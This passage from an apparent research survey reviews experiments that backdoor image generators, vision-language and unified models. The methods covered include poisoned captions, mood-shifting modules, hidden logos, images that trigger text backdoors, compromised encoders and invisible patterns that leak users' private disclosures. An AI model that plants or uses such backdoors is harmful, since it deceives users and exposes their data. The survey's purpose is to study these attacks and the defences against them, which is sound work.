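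Naseh and colleagues also tried OpenBias, a tool that looks for biases nobody has specified in advance. A language model proposes prompts and possible biases, the generator draws the pictures, and a vision-language model checks them for those biases. On the model with the doctor backdoor, OpenBias needed about 22,000 pictures, and race did not rank among the strongest biases. This test covered only one backdoor, but the difficulty is general, because the tool can find a bias only if its prompts activate it, and few of them are likely to contain both trigger words.

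The trigger was less exact than intended. The planted feature appeared in 72.5% of the pictures when "nurse" replaced "doctor", 77.0% when "physician" did, and 79.0% when "studying" replaced "reading". The backdoor was designed to respond to a pair of tokens, but it came close to responding to a whole topic, medical staff looking at documents. Both users and testers would be more likely to encounter a backdoor this broad.

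It is less clear whether ordinary users would notice the bias. Naseh and colleagues argue that people who get the picture they asked for seldom look further, and that a bias attracts less attention if it appears in only some pictures. This is plausible, but they did not test it on ordinary users, and the human checkers in their study knew which feature to look for.

They also adapted *Rickrolling the Artist* to their five biases and concluded that it was too inflexible. Their figures only partly support this. The older method reached between 70% and 96% on four of the biases and did badly only on the top hat, at 15%. Their stronger objection is that the older method requires control of the text encoder, which someone who only contributes pictures does not have.

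### Changing the mood, adding a logo, hiding the poison

Three later designs differ in what they hide. In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) shifted the mood of a picture instead of a feature that a checker could name. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made a generator add a logo to its pictures without any trigger. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned caption still describes its picture correctly.

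| Design | What the attacker must control | When it acts | What a victim could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Bias Injection | the generator's files, or the service that runs it | on every prompt | an extra module in the files; a lasting gloomy or cheerful tone |
| Silent Branding | a large share of the training pictures | on any prompt, some of the time | the same logo turning up across many pictures |
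| Clean-label attack | some training pictures and their captions | on a certain choice of words and sentence structure | very little in the data; possibly the triggered picture itself |

**Mood.** Huang, Jin and colleagues took 200 neutral descriptions of everyday scenes and had GPT-4 add gloomy adjectives to them. They converted both versions into vectors and averaged the differences to get a single direction d that represents gloominess. A small module placed after the text encoder then adds this direction to the encoded prompt. If v is the prompt's vector, the drawing network receives v + a(v) ⊙ d, where a(v) is a set of factors that scale each part of d to suit the prompt. The generator's own weights don't change. In the resulting pictures, a woman closes her mouth and looks more serious, a dog's ears droop, or a street looks darker and more worn.

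LLaVA compared each altered picture with the original. For scenes with people in Stable Diffusion 2.1, it rated the altered picture more negative 80.2% of the time. Adding gloomy adjectives to the prompt instead gave a higher rate, 89.1%, but changed the pictures much more. A module made from descriptions of people also worked on pictures of animals, 95.1% of which LLaVA rated more negative.

The effect on people was much weaker in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, where the gloomy module reached 35.1%. The cheerful module reached 60.9%, but that figure means little because when LLaVA was shown two identical SDXL pictures side by side, it called the second one more positive 46.9% of the time. Identical pictures cannot differ in mood, so the 46.9% must largely reflect LLaVA's errors, although Huang, Jin and colleagues attribute it to SDXL's tendency to draw cheerful scenes.

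Their test with 24 people is more informative. Participants saw pairs of pictures, one original and one altered, and first picked the one more likely to contain an implanted bias. They chose the altered picture 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and were unsure the rest of the time. Asked next which picture was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. So they could see the change in mood but could not tell that it came from tampering. Real users would find tampering even harder to detect, since they have no original for comparison. But they might become suspicious after seeing hundreds of pictures from the same generator in which nobody smiles.

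The module has no trigger, so it creates an ordinary bias that affects everyone who uses the altered generator. Huang, Jin and colleagues note that a service could apply it only to users from certain places. The user's location would then act as a backdoor trigger, and a tester elsewhere would get pictures without the planted bias.

Image generators can learn to reproduce an object that recurs in their training pictures, even if the captions never mention it. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that left it out, and the toy then appeared in pictures of unrelated scenes. They then blended logos into existing training pictures, on objects where a logo might naturally appear, and left the captions unchanged. Their main tests used eight invented logos, so SDXL could not have known them beforehand.

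Without a trigger, the attack required poisoning much of the training data. The logo appeared in 10.5% of generated pictures when a quarter of the training pictures carried it, 25.6% when half did, and 45.0% when all did. Tying the logo to a particular object required far less poisoned data. With only 5% of the training data poisoned, the logo appeared in 48.5% of the pictures generated from prompts that mentioned a backpack. An attack without a trigger is therefore harder to carry out for a contributor who supplies only a small part of a dataset.

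Human reviewers checked 25 altered pictures mixed with 25 untouched ones and rejected few of the altered ones. When GPT-4o checked pictures one at a time, it rejected the altered ones only about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals. It did much better when Jang and colleagues gave it several pictures together, because the repeated logo was then visible. It then found the logo in further pictures. They gave examples of this defence but did not measure how well it works on a large dataset. A reviewer might spot a familiar brand sooner than an invented one.

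The logos can spread from one generator to another. When Jang and colleagues trained a second generator on pictures from the poisoned one, its pictures contained the logo too. They suggest that repeated exposure would make people like the brand, an effect psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, but they did not test this.

A 2026 paper describes a clean-label attack, which pairs each poisoned picture with a caption that fits it and adds noise to the picture that people can barely see. Many earlier attacks used mismatched captions, which a filter or a careful reviewer could catch. The trigger combines particular synonyms with a particular sentence structure, so no single word reveals it. The paper reports that the attack had a high success rate and got past common defences, including commercial content filters.

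The paper describes its attack as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, although the poisoned pairs of Naseh and colleagues also fit their captions. Their pictures visibly contain the planted feature, so a reviewer who compared 400 of them might notice all the red ties, whereas the noise in this attack is invisible. Hiding the poison in the training data does not necessarily hide the bias in the output, since a user will notice at once if the attacker has chosen a violent or indecent picture.

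### Backdoors from a handful of pictures

Hobbyists often teach a generator a new subject, such as their own dog, from a few photographs. This is called personalisation, and it takes minutes because it changes only a small part of the model. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues used it as an attack by pairing a phrase with pictures of something else. After they linked "beautiful car" to several photographs of a Chow Chow, their generator drew that dog whenever the phrase appeared, but drew normal cars for prompts that used only "car".

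They compared two ways of doing this. The first, based on a method called Textual Inversion, adds a new entry for the trigger phrase to the text encoder's dictionary. If a prompt doesn't contain the phrase, the new entry never reaches the drawing network, so the backdoor stays inactive. The second, based on a method called DreamBooth, keeps the existing dictionary and retrains the drawing network to link the vectors of existing words to the new pictures. The Textual Inversion approach was clearly better at both producing the target and leaving the results of other prompts unchanged.

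The attacker here controls the whole training process and publishes the resulting model. The attack needs only a few pictures, or even one, compared with the hundreds of pairs used in BadT2I, and it can target one particular object or person. The experiment is weak evidence about hidden bias, because a user who asks for a car and gets a dog will know that something is wrong. It matters more as a warning about shared files, since a personalised model from a stranger may respond to trigger phrases that its description does not mention.

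### Which generators the experiments covered

Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion. Naseh and colleagues tested version 2, SDXL, its faster variant SDXL-Turbo, and the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3. Huang, Jin and colleagues worked mainly with version 2.1 but also tested SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX-schnell and MUSE, which is not a diffusion model. Their gloomy module made 91.2% of MUSE's pictures and about 65% of FLUX's more negative, as rated by LLaVA. Jang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX. When every training picture was altered, the logo appeared in 23.9% of FLUX's pictures and 45.0% of SDXL's, but Jang and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly because the two models differ in design and resolution.

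The newest generators the three groups tested, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, date from 2024, and the groups did not test the ones people use in late 2026. None of them planted a bias in a closed commercial service. Naseh and colleagues used Midjourney only as the source of the poisoned pictures. Unified models, which generate both text and images with the same network, also need separate tests.

Newer designs have not been consistently harder to bias. The doctor backdoor raised the share of dark-skinned doctors by 63 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 2, 59 in SDXL-Turbo and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. The increases for Einstein's top hat followed the opposite order, at about 41, 46 and 63 points respectively.

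## Experiments on triggers that cross from text input to image input

The backdoored image generators responded to words in the prompt, but a vision-language model also takes pictures as input, which gives an attacker another way to trigger a backdoor. Someone who cannot change the user's prompt may still be able to supply a picture, for example by placing it on a web page that an agent will open. In October 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues reported tests of whether a picture can trigger a backdoor that the model learned entirely from text.

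### The trigger's vector in a picture

Suppose a model has learned to insult the user whenever the prompt contains "lantern". Because the language model processes word and image vectors the same way, a picture whose encoding contains the vector for "lantern" should have the same effect as typing the word.

Wang, Yang and colleagues state this as a hypothesis about models that use self-attention, which combines information from all the vectors in a sequence by the same rules. According to the hypothesis, the trigger's vector activates the backdoor anywhere in the sequence, whether it came from text or an image. Let ε be the image encoder, π the projector and τ the trigger's vector. If the hypothesis is true and ε and π have inverses, someone can work backwards from τ to a picture x with π(ε(x)) = τ, and that picture will activate the backdoor as reliably as the trigger word does.

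Both assumptions are open to doubt. Real image encoders have no usable inverse, and some vectors may not correspond to any picture. The researchers therefore search for a small change δ to an existing picture x that brings part of π(ε(x + δ)) close to τ, but the search may fail. They base the assumption about position on having observed that a text trigger works anywhere in the prompt. But a model may learn to ignore position only if the trigger's position varied during training.

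### Tests with the vector put in directly

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested 13 released models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model 16 times, once for every combination of four target behaviours and four triggers, producing 208 backdoored models. The target behaviours were refusing every request, insulting the user, complying with unsafe requests, and classifying every film review as negative. The triggers were an invented word, a company's name, several words scattered through the prompt, and a phrase that always came at the beginning. The training examples contained no images, and the fine-tuning left the image encoder unchanged.

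To compare models whose text triggers worked to different degrees, the researchers defined a relative-improvement score. Let b be the attack success rate without a trigger, t the rate with the text trigger, and m the rate with the trigger in the picture. If m is at least as high as b, the score is

(m − b) / (t − b)

For example, if a model shows the target behaviour 5% of the time without a trigger, 85% with the text trigger and 45% with the picture, the score is 40/80, or 0.5, because the picture raised the rate half as much as the text trigger did. If the rate with the picture (m) is lower than the rate without a trigger (b), the score is (m − b)/b, which is negative.

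The score can exceed 1, and the paper claims that moving the trigger from the text into the picture raised the success rate by up to 330%. That figure matches a version of Gemma-3 4B that insulted the user in 18.5% of tests with the text trigger and 80% with the trigger in the picture. The text trigger had worked almost every time without a picture but mostly failed when the model had to describe a photograph, so much of the gain comes from the text trigger's low success rate on that task.

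Most of the scores come from tests that changed the model's encoding of an image rather than the image itself. The researchers let the model encode a plain black or white image, or a photograph, and then replaced some of the resulting vectors, usually a tenth, with the trigger's own. This tests the hypothesis about the language model, but not whether any picture could produce such vectors.

Most of the scores were positive, but they varied widely between models. In one version of Gemma-3 4B, replacing a single image vector raised the refusal rate from 0% to 99%. The same replacement had no effect in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 7B. Replacing more vectors usually strengthened the effect, but in a version of InternVL-3 1B trained to insult the user, the effect was strong with 10% of the vectors replaced and almost gone with 30%.

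Some backdoors were poorly hidden when the input included a photograph. All four versions of InternVL-3 14B trained to refuse did so for every photograph, even without a trigger. The researchers excluded 26 of the 208 models from their analysis of photographs because these models either behaved this way or gave empty or non-English answers. Text-only training had evidently not taught them when to behave normally with a photograph.

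The photograph tests also cast doubt on the claim that a trigger's position does not matter. They covered refusals and insults, so each trigger had up to 26 tests. With a tenth of the vectors replaced, the invented word raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points in 17 of 26 tests, and most of the others had little room for an increase. The phrase that always came at the beginning of the prompt produced a rise that large in only 7 of 25. A model trained with its trigger in only one place may have learned that place as part of the trigger. But the number of words may also matter, because the trigger made of several scattered words succeeded in 12 of 25 tests.

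### Tests with real altered photographs

An attacker who can only supply a picture cannot replace vectors inside the model. For a more realistic test, Wang, Yang and colleagues took eight of the backdoored models and altered 100 photographs for each to try to activate the backdoor. Their method, vector matching, adjusts a photograph until its encoding resembles the trigger's vector. They compared it with ordinary optimisation, which adjusts the photograph to make the target answer more likely. Both methods had up to 500 rounds per photograph. The table compares the results with those for the same models when a tenth of the vectors were replaced.

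| Model | Target behaviour | Success rate with vectors replaced | Photographs solved by vector matching | Photographs solved by ordinary optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | insult | 100% | none | none |
| Gemma-3 4B | refusal | 100% | 4% | none |
| InternVL-3 1B | insult | 69% | 48% | 71% |
| InternVL-3 2B | refusal | 90% | 83% | 24% |
| InternVL-3 8B | refusal | 65% | 4% | none |
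| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B | insult | 100% | none | none |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 7B | insult | 79% | none | none |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 13B | refusal | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Vector matching found working photographs for five of the eight models, and ordinary optimisation for three. In the three models where both methods failed, replacing the vectors directly had worked 79% to 100% of the time. The language model therefore responded to the trigger's vector, but the search did not find a photograph that produced it. This suggests that the assumption of an invertible encoder is the weaker part of the theory in practice, although a longer search might have found more photographs. Vector matching needed less computation than ordinary optimisation because it runs only the encoder and projector. On the largest LLaVA model, each round took about 1/22 as much computation.

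These photographs may not work by activating the backdoor. They closely resemble adversarial inputs, which can make an unaltered model misbehave too. The best evidence that the backdoor is responsible is that vector matching steers towards the trigger, not the target answer. It still produced that answer in two models where ordinary optimisation failed completely, though only for four photographs in a hundred, and it did much better than ordinary optimisation on InternVL-3 2B. The researchers do not report the obvious control, which is to show the same photographs to each model as it was before the backdoor was planted. If the original model also refused or insulted the user, the photograph would be an ordinary adversarial input.

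They describe the changes as nearly invisible and show an example in which ordinary optimisation left much more obvious marks. They chose that example for its unusually clear contrast, and say the two methods differed only slightly in most other cases.

This attack requires the model's weights and the trigger. Whoever planted the backdoor in an open-weight model already has both, but outsiders would first have to discover the trigger. Anyone who could type the trigger into the prompt would not need an image to activate the backdoor.

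Llama-3.2 11B gave a different result. It uses cross-attention, a design that keeps image vectors out of the sequence of words and feeds them to the language model through separate layers. Replacing between 10% and 90% of its image vectors never produced the target behaviour, even in the three versions whose text trigger worked every time with photographs. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as a possible defence, but they call the result preliminary and note that the design may lower performance and that attackers might adapt to it.

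### A backdoor in the connecting part

An attacker can also prepare a model in advance so that triggers cross between text and images. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, planted a backdoor in the connector, their name for the projector and similar parts that join an encoder to a language model. In their scenario, the victim gets the encoder and language model from official sources and only the connector from the attacker. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector has about 21 million weights, far less than 1% of the number in the language model.

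The poisoned connector learns from examples in a single medium to link one small region of the shared embedding space with the target answer. To trigger the backdoor from another medium, the attacker has to alter an input until its vectors fall near the centre of that region. An ordinary input from another medium will not land there by accident, because vectors from different media stay partly separate even in a shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

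The attack worked far more consistently than the altered photographs in *Under the Skin*. On two models, PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, the success rate exceeded 95% for most combinations of media, and clean inputs never set off the backdoor. A likely reason for the greater consistency is that the attacker creates the region and can make it easy to reach, whereas the vector of an existing trigger word lies wherever the original training put it. The attacker needs only public copies of the system's parts, not access to the finished system, but the altered input must come with a matching text prompt.

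The attack might also work with sound, since PandaGPT and NExT-GPT accept sound as well as pictures and nothing in the attack's design restricts it to pictures. There is little other evidence about sound. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested only transfer from text to images. The speech models that responded to Judi Dench's voice had learned that trigger from recordings, so it did not cross from another medium.

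### Training with triggers in both media

Another experiment suggests that a backdoor can depend much more on text than on images. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They used one trigger in the picture and another in the instruction, which were meant to make the model draw a fixed image, such as a cat, whatever the user had asked for. The model relied almost wholly on the text trigger, a result they call backdoor modality collapse.

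They measured this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the two triggers. For each combination of triggers S, the researchers compute a value v(S), which is the output's similarity to the attacker's target minus its similarity to the normal output. A trigger's share is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when the other trigger is already present. For the text trigger T and the image trigger I, the text share is

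φ_T = ½[v(T) − v(none)] + ½[v(I and T) − v(I)]

Suppose v is −0.50 with no trigger, −0.40 with the image trigger, 0.40 with the text trigger and 0.45 with both. The text trigger adds 0.90 on its own and 0.85 when the image trigger is present, so its share is the average, 0.875. The image trigger adds 0.10 on its own and 0.05 when the text trigger is present, so its share is 0.075. The shares add up to 0.95, the total increase from −0.50 to 0.45. They are amounts of similarity, not proportions, so they need not add up to 1.

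The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects, which in the example is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.10 = −0.05. A positive interaction would mean that the triggers strengthen each other, and a negative one that they overlap or interfere.

The experiment tested three pairs of triggers, each at three poisoning levels. In half of the runs, every poisoned example contained both triggers. In the other half, some poisoned examples contained only the image trigger, some only the text trigger, and some both. The table gives the range of results for each pair.

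| Trigger in the picture | Text share | Image share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| white box | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.004 to 0.034 | −0.07 to −0.01 |
| eyeglasses | 0.74 to 0.89 | 0.09 to 0.14 | −0.22 to −0.15 |
| stop sign | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.004 to 0.005 | −0.01 in every run |

When Wang, Dai and colleagues trained models with only an image trigger, the success rate was between 61% and 78%, compared with 99.6% for each text trigger alone. Training on both together held the image trigger back. This may be partly because a model can fit poisoned examples that all contain both triggers by learning only the easier one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the image trigger did just as badly when some examples required the model to respond to it alone.

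The researchers suggest that the text trigger gives a stronger and more consistent signal during training, and that the model discards fine detail in pictures because such detail is harder to align with text. They tested neither explanation. All the results come from one model and one collection of face photographs, and in the clean examples the model only had to reproduce the picture it received. A model trained on more varied edits might make more use of an image trigger.

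These findings are compatible with *Under the Skin* because the two experiments tested different things. Wang, Dai and colleagues tested which trigger a model learns when its training data contains both a text trigger and an image trigger, and found that it learns the text one. Wang, Yang and colleagues started with a backdoor trained only on text, then computed a picture to imitate the trigger word. A model can ignore a white box in a picture and still respond to a picture whose vectors resemble those of a word it has learned. The models also differ in design. InstructPix2Pix receives the encoded instruction and the encoded picture as separate inputs, whereas the vulnerable vision-language models put words and image patches into one sequence.

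The experiments give no reason to expect ordinary pictures to activate a text backdoor; someone has to compute a picture that does.

### A backdoor in a shared image encoder

Builders often leave the image encoder frozen, and it may come from another organisation. LLaVA, for example, uses an encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, showed that a backdoor in such an encoder passes to the models built on it. The trigger in their attack, BadVision, is a faint pattern that works on any picture. When the pattern is present, the altered encoder produces nearly the same vectors as it would for a target image the attacker chose.

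The language model then describes the target image, in its own words, instead of the real one. It can answer follow-up questions consistently because every answer draws on the same false vectors. Many earlier backdoors in vision-language models could only insert a fixed sentence. The false description would be harder to recognise as an attack because it looks like an ordinary mistake in reading the picture.

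Liu and Zhang report an attack success rate above 99%. Across eight benchmarks, the trigger caused a relative error of 77.6% in the models' understanding of pictures. The attacker needs a clean copy of the encoder and a set of images, but no knowledge of the models that will use the encoder. Poisoning the encoder's training data was much less effective. Two earlier attacks of that kind barely moved the encodings of triggered pictures toward the target, so the threat comes more from encoder suppliers than from data contributors.

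In the same study, a similarly faint universal adversarial pattern was much less effective without a backdoor, so the changes to the encoder must account for much of BadVision's effect.

In BadVision, the attacker both plants and uses the trigger in images, and only the consequences appear in text, so it is not a case of trigger transfer. The altered text encoder in *Rickrolling the Artist* did the reverse, turning a trigger in the prompt into a false picture. Freezing the encoder, which Wang, Yang and colleagues regard as an obstacle to planting visual backdoors, does not help if the encoder was already compromised when the builder obtained it.

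### Attacks that involve two media without transfer

Attacks with "cross-modal" in their titles often don't use a trigger that moves between media. In *BadCM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) attacked search systems that find text for a picture or pictures for a text. An altered picture made the system return text from a category the attacker had chosen, and altered text made it return pictures from the chosen category. The input and the result belong to different media, but each trigger works only in the medium where the attacker planted it.

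With 5% of the training data poisoned, the image triggers scored between 68 and 87 out of 100 on a measure of how highly the attacker's category ranked in the results. The text triggers scored 61 and 65. Accuracy on ordinary searches stayed within 0.2 points of the clean system's. Zhang and colleagues give no ranking score for the clean system, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the backdoor.

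A single trigger can also reach a model as both image and text. *Meme Trojan* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attacks detectors of hateful memes, which examine both a meme's picture and the words printed on it. Software extracts the words from the picture and passes them to a text encoder. The trigger is a small mark that looks like punctuation. The attacker adds it only to the image, but the software also reads it as text, so the attack does not depend on a shared embedding space.

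Dual-key backdoors are the opposite of transfer, because a trigger in one medium is not enough to activate them. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe TrojVQA, a 2022 attack on models that answer questions about pictures. It requires one trigger in the picture and another in the question, so a tester who came across only one of them would see nothing unusual.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tested backdoors that need triggers in more than one input to models that control robots. These models take in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state (the position of its joints). One backdoor required triggers in the state and the instruction, and another required triggers in all three inputs. The backdoors succeeded 63% to 71% of the time in tests on two sets of robot tasks. A different word in the instruction switched them off even when the physical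 triggers were still present.

A third version was meant to require both the state and the image trigger, but it did so on only one set of tasks. When the robot sorted cubes, the success rate was 79% with both triggers and 0% with an incomplete set. When it picked up and placed objects, the rates were 43% and 46%, so the backdoor did not require both triggers. To prevent this, Syeda and Elmahallawy had included training examples in which a partial trigger led to normal behaviour. Such examples evidently do not guarantee that a backdoor will require every trigger the attacker intended.

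## Experiments in which one backdoor changes both pictures and words

Text-to-image generators produce only pictures and vision-language models produce only text, but a unified model produces both in one conversation, so a single trigger can slant both. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun and colleagues describe their backdoor as the first in a unified model. If a user asks one of their backdoored models for a picture of a bus shelter, and the request happens to contain the word "proud", the model puts an unrequested rainbow flag on the shelter's poster. It then writes a sentence, also unrequested, that repeats the flag's message and adds a web link.

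### Two links that form a chain

The attacker trains two associations. The first, from text to image, pairs requests containing the trigger word with pictures containing the symbol. The second, from image to text, pairs the same pictures with a sentence promoting what the symbol stands for. In the version that only poisons data, no training example contains both the trigger word and the planted sentence.

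The two links combine because the text a unified model writes depends on the picture it has just drawn. If x is the user's request, V the event that the symbol appears in the picture and T the event that the planted sentence follows, then

P(V and T | x) = P(V | x) × P(T | x, V)

The first link raises P(V | x) for requests with the trigger word, and the second raises P(T | x, V).

A picture can also start the second half of the chain without the trigger word. Braun and colleagues showed a poisoned model 300 new pictures of the anarchy symbol, some from the web and some AI-generated, and it wrote the planted text for 84% of them. In *Under the Skin*, by contrast, someone had to compute a special photograph to activate the backdoor, because the model had learned its trigger only from text.

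### Results on two small models

The main tests used Liquid and Janus-Pro, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. Liquid handles pictures and words in the same way throughout, while Janus-Pro has separate parts for reading pictures and drawing them. The data-only attack poisoned 1% of the training examples, and the planted symbols were a rainbow flag, an anarchy symbol and a pear, the logo of an invented brand.

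In the second attack, the attacker controls the training. The attacker explicitly asks an unaltered copy of the model for, say, a McDonald's poster, and trains the altered model to draw the same thing when the prompt contains the trigger word instead. In both attacks, training changed only a LoRA adapter.

Each backdoored model received 1,000 requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 checked the pictures for the symbol, and a text counted as a success if it contained a planted keyword, such as the web link. The table gives the success rates with the trigger.

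| Attacker controls | Planted content | Liquid: picture | Liquid: text | Liquid: both | Janus-Pro: picture | Janus-Pro: text | Janus-Pro: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data | rainbow flag | 58.8% | 79.2% | 48.4% | 91.0% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| 1% of the data | anarchy symbol | 59.4% | 94.8% | 57.2% | 78.9% | 99.8% | 78.8% |
| 1% of the data | pear logo | 32.8% | 69.6% | 28.3% | 21.7% | 32.4% | 20.3% |
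| the training | rainbow flag | 58.2% | 93.4% | 57.8% | 41.3% | 88.2% | 35.0% |
| the training | smoking | 68.4% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 45.3% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| the training | McDonald's | 45.8% | 82.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% | 78.3% | 41.1% |

Without the trigger, the rate was 0% in every row. In every case, the backdoor failed more often at the picture than at the text, which nearly always followed once the symbol had appeared.

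Controlling the training did not always make a backdoor more effective. On Janus-Pro, the rainbow flag backdoor worked far better with poisoned data (90.3%) than with direct training (35.0%). This is probably because direct training relied on the unaltered model's own drawings, and Janus-Pro drew a recognisable rainbow flag only 43.6% of the time when explicitly asked for one. An attacker could avoid this limit by supplying better pictures.

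The trigger word can be unrelated to the planted content. In another test on Liquid, the trigger "pillow" produced smoking scenes with matching text almost as often (66.2%) as "tobacco" did (66.8%). A model's owner therefore can't limit the search for a trigger to words related to the content they suspect was planted.

A higher poisoning rate made the backdoor stronger but less well hidden. Raising the rate for the anarchy symbol from 1% to 10%, with the same length of training, increased joint success on Liquid from 44.5% to 86.4%. At 10%, the model also produced the target in 5.7% of tests without the trigger.

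A poisoned model could look like an improvement to an owner who compared it with the original. Models trained on data that was 1% poisoned produced pictures that scored better on a standard quality measure than those from the untouched models, because the other 99% of the data consisted of good pictures. But their scores on yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains fell by between one and five points.

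Human raters checked the picture half of the attack in versions of the models trained without the second link. The attack success rates calculated from their 48,000 ratings correlated strongly (0.88) with Gemini's, though the raters were stricter than Gemini about symbols drawn slightly wrong. Raters were asked specific questions, such as whether the picture showed the anarchy symbol, so their ratings confirm that the symbols were there but not that an ordinary user would notice them.

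The attack worked much less well on a third unified model, Anole. With poisoned data, joint success was 15.4% for the rainbow flag and 0.8% for the anarchy symbol. With direct training, the flag appeared in 16.2% of pictures and the planted text in 16.4% of answers, but they appeared together only 2.8% of the time. That is close to the 2.7% expected if the two were independent, so Anole had learned each half of the backdoor without connecting them.

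All these models are small and open, and Braun and colleagues did not test a commercial assistant. They also trained each backdoored model only once, so the figures do not show how much the result varies between training runs.

### Replacing the picture link

To test whether the chain depends on the picture, Braun and colleagues trained two alternatives to its second link in the rainbow flag scenario. One tied the planted sentence directly to the trigger word, without a picture. The other tied it to arbitrary pictures that did not show the flag. The table gives the joint success rate with the trigger, and in brackets the rate without it.

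| The planted sentence follows | Liquid, 1% of the data | Janus-Pro, 1% of the data | Liquid, direct training | Janus-Pro, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the planted picture | 48.4% (0%) | 90.3% (0%) | 57.8% (0%) | 35.0% (0%) |
| any picture | 36.2% (11.0%) | 58.8% (13.3%) | 10.2% (4.0%) | 42.1% (20.9%) |
| the trigger word | 14.8% (0%) | 22.7% (0%) | 9.8% (0%) | 5.4% (0%) |

The direct text link did badly in all four cases. Braun and colleagues explain that the model has to generate a whole picture between the trigger word and the sentence, which weakens the word's influence. The direct link was also at a disadvantage because its training examples went straight from word to sentence, whereas in the test a picture always came between them. The second alternative avoids that problem but still mostly fell short, and it often produced the target without the trigger. Together with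 the 84% success rate for outside pictures, these results are good evidence that the planted picture can trigger the text, and that training on that picture keeps the backdoor inactive at other times.

There is weaker evidence that the model must draw a visible symbol before it will write the planted text. The success rates imply that when Gemini found no anarchy symbol in a picture by the poisoned Janus-Pro, the planted text still followed more than 99% of the time. For the pear logo, the text followed 15% of the time when the logo was absent and 94% when it was present. Braun and colleagues suggest that partial traces of a symbol are enough to activate the text. The human ratings support this for Liquid, where raters saw the anarchy symbol clearly in 55% of pictures and its key features in another 31%. For Janus-Pro, however, they saw no sign of it in 22%. Those pictures came from the versions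 without the second link, so the comparison is rough. The trigger word may also contribute to the effect, because it is still in the context when the model starts to write. Researchers could test this by keeping the word but swapping in a clean picture before the model writes.

### Training on shared pairs in both directions

A developer can use any pair of a picture and a text to train the model to draw the picture from the text, to write the text from the picture, or both. Developers differ in how much of their data they use both ways. Using all of it both ways disrupts the attack because the poisoned picture is paired with both an ordinary-looking request and the planted sentence. The model then also learns to answer the picture with the request, which conflicts with the planted sentence.

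On Liquid, with each direction used half the time, joint success fell from 57.2% to 2.4% for the anarchy symbol, from 48.4% to 0% for the rainbow flag and from 28.3% to 7.8% for the pear logo. Picture quality declined slightly. Braun and colleagues report only the joint rate for these tests, and say that the defence breaks the connection between pictures and text without removing a backdoor in either one. The model might therefore still draw the symbol but stop writing about it.

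This defence works only for a developer who trains the model on data that someone else has poisoned. A malicious supplier who runs the training would leave the defence out, and someone who downloads the finished weights has no training pairs to reverse. Filtering requests is not a good substitute. Trigger words such as "proud" are normal in requests for pictures, so four off-the-shelf scanners flagged few or none of the requests that contained one.

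### Pictures that leak an earlier conversation

Text in a chat can also affect a later picture, through the same context that lets a picture affect later text. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, used this to make a model reveal what its user had told it. If the user mentions being pregnant, for example, and later asks in the same chat for a picture of something else, the backdoored model adds a pattern to that picture that people can't see. An attacker who finds the picture online can detect the pattern with a matching decoder. The attack would work even if the user ran the model on a private computer to keep the conversation confidential.

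The experiments covered 13 disclosures, including depression, religion and a criminal record, on two open models, OmniGen2 and BAGEL-7B. The tests used wordings that had not appeared in training, such as a remark about a due date, so each disclosure acted as a topic trigger. On average, the decoder identified 70% of the pictures that followed a disclosure and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The detection rate varied widely, reaching 100% for depression on OmniGen2. The decoder could still detect the pattern after resizing and compression, and up to three unrelated exchanges between the disclosure and the picture made little difference.

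A flagged picture would still be uncertain evidence about any one person. If one picture in a hundred came from a chat with the disclosure, 10,000 pictures would yield 70 correct flags and 99 false ones.

The unaltered BAGEL leaked almost nothing about earlier conversation. OmniGen2 leaked more, especially about pregnancy, but through visible changes to the picture. The planted pattern was hard to find without the decoder. Braun and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and these ranked a marked picture above an unmarked one between 46% and 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They advise starting a new chat before asking for a picture.

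The attacker in these experiments controls the model's weights, and Braun and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data alone would be enough. The backdoor shows that text can change a picture without any visible sign in diffusion models, which draw by removing noise instead of generating picture tokens one by one, but it does not bias what the user sees.

### Whether a matching picture makes a message more persuasive

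*Token by Token, Compromised* claims that a matching picture and text are more believable together, but Braun and colleagues did not test this on readers. Psychologists have studied a related question, whether people believe a claim more readily when a picture accompanies it, even one that proves nothing, such as a photograph of a thermometer beside the false claim that the liquid metal inside is magnesium.

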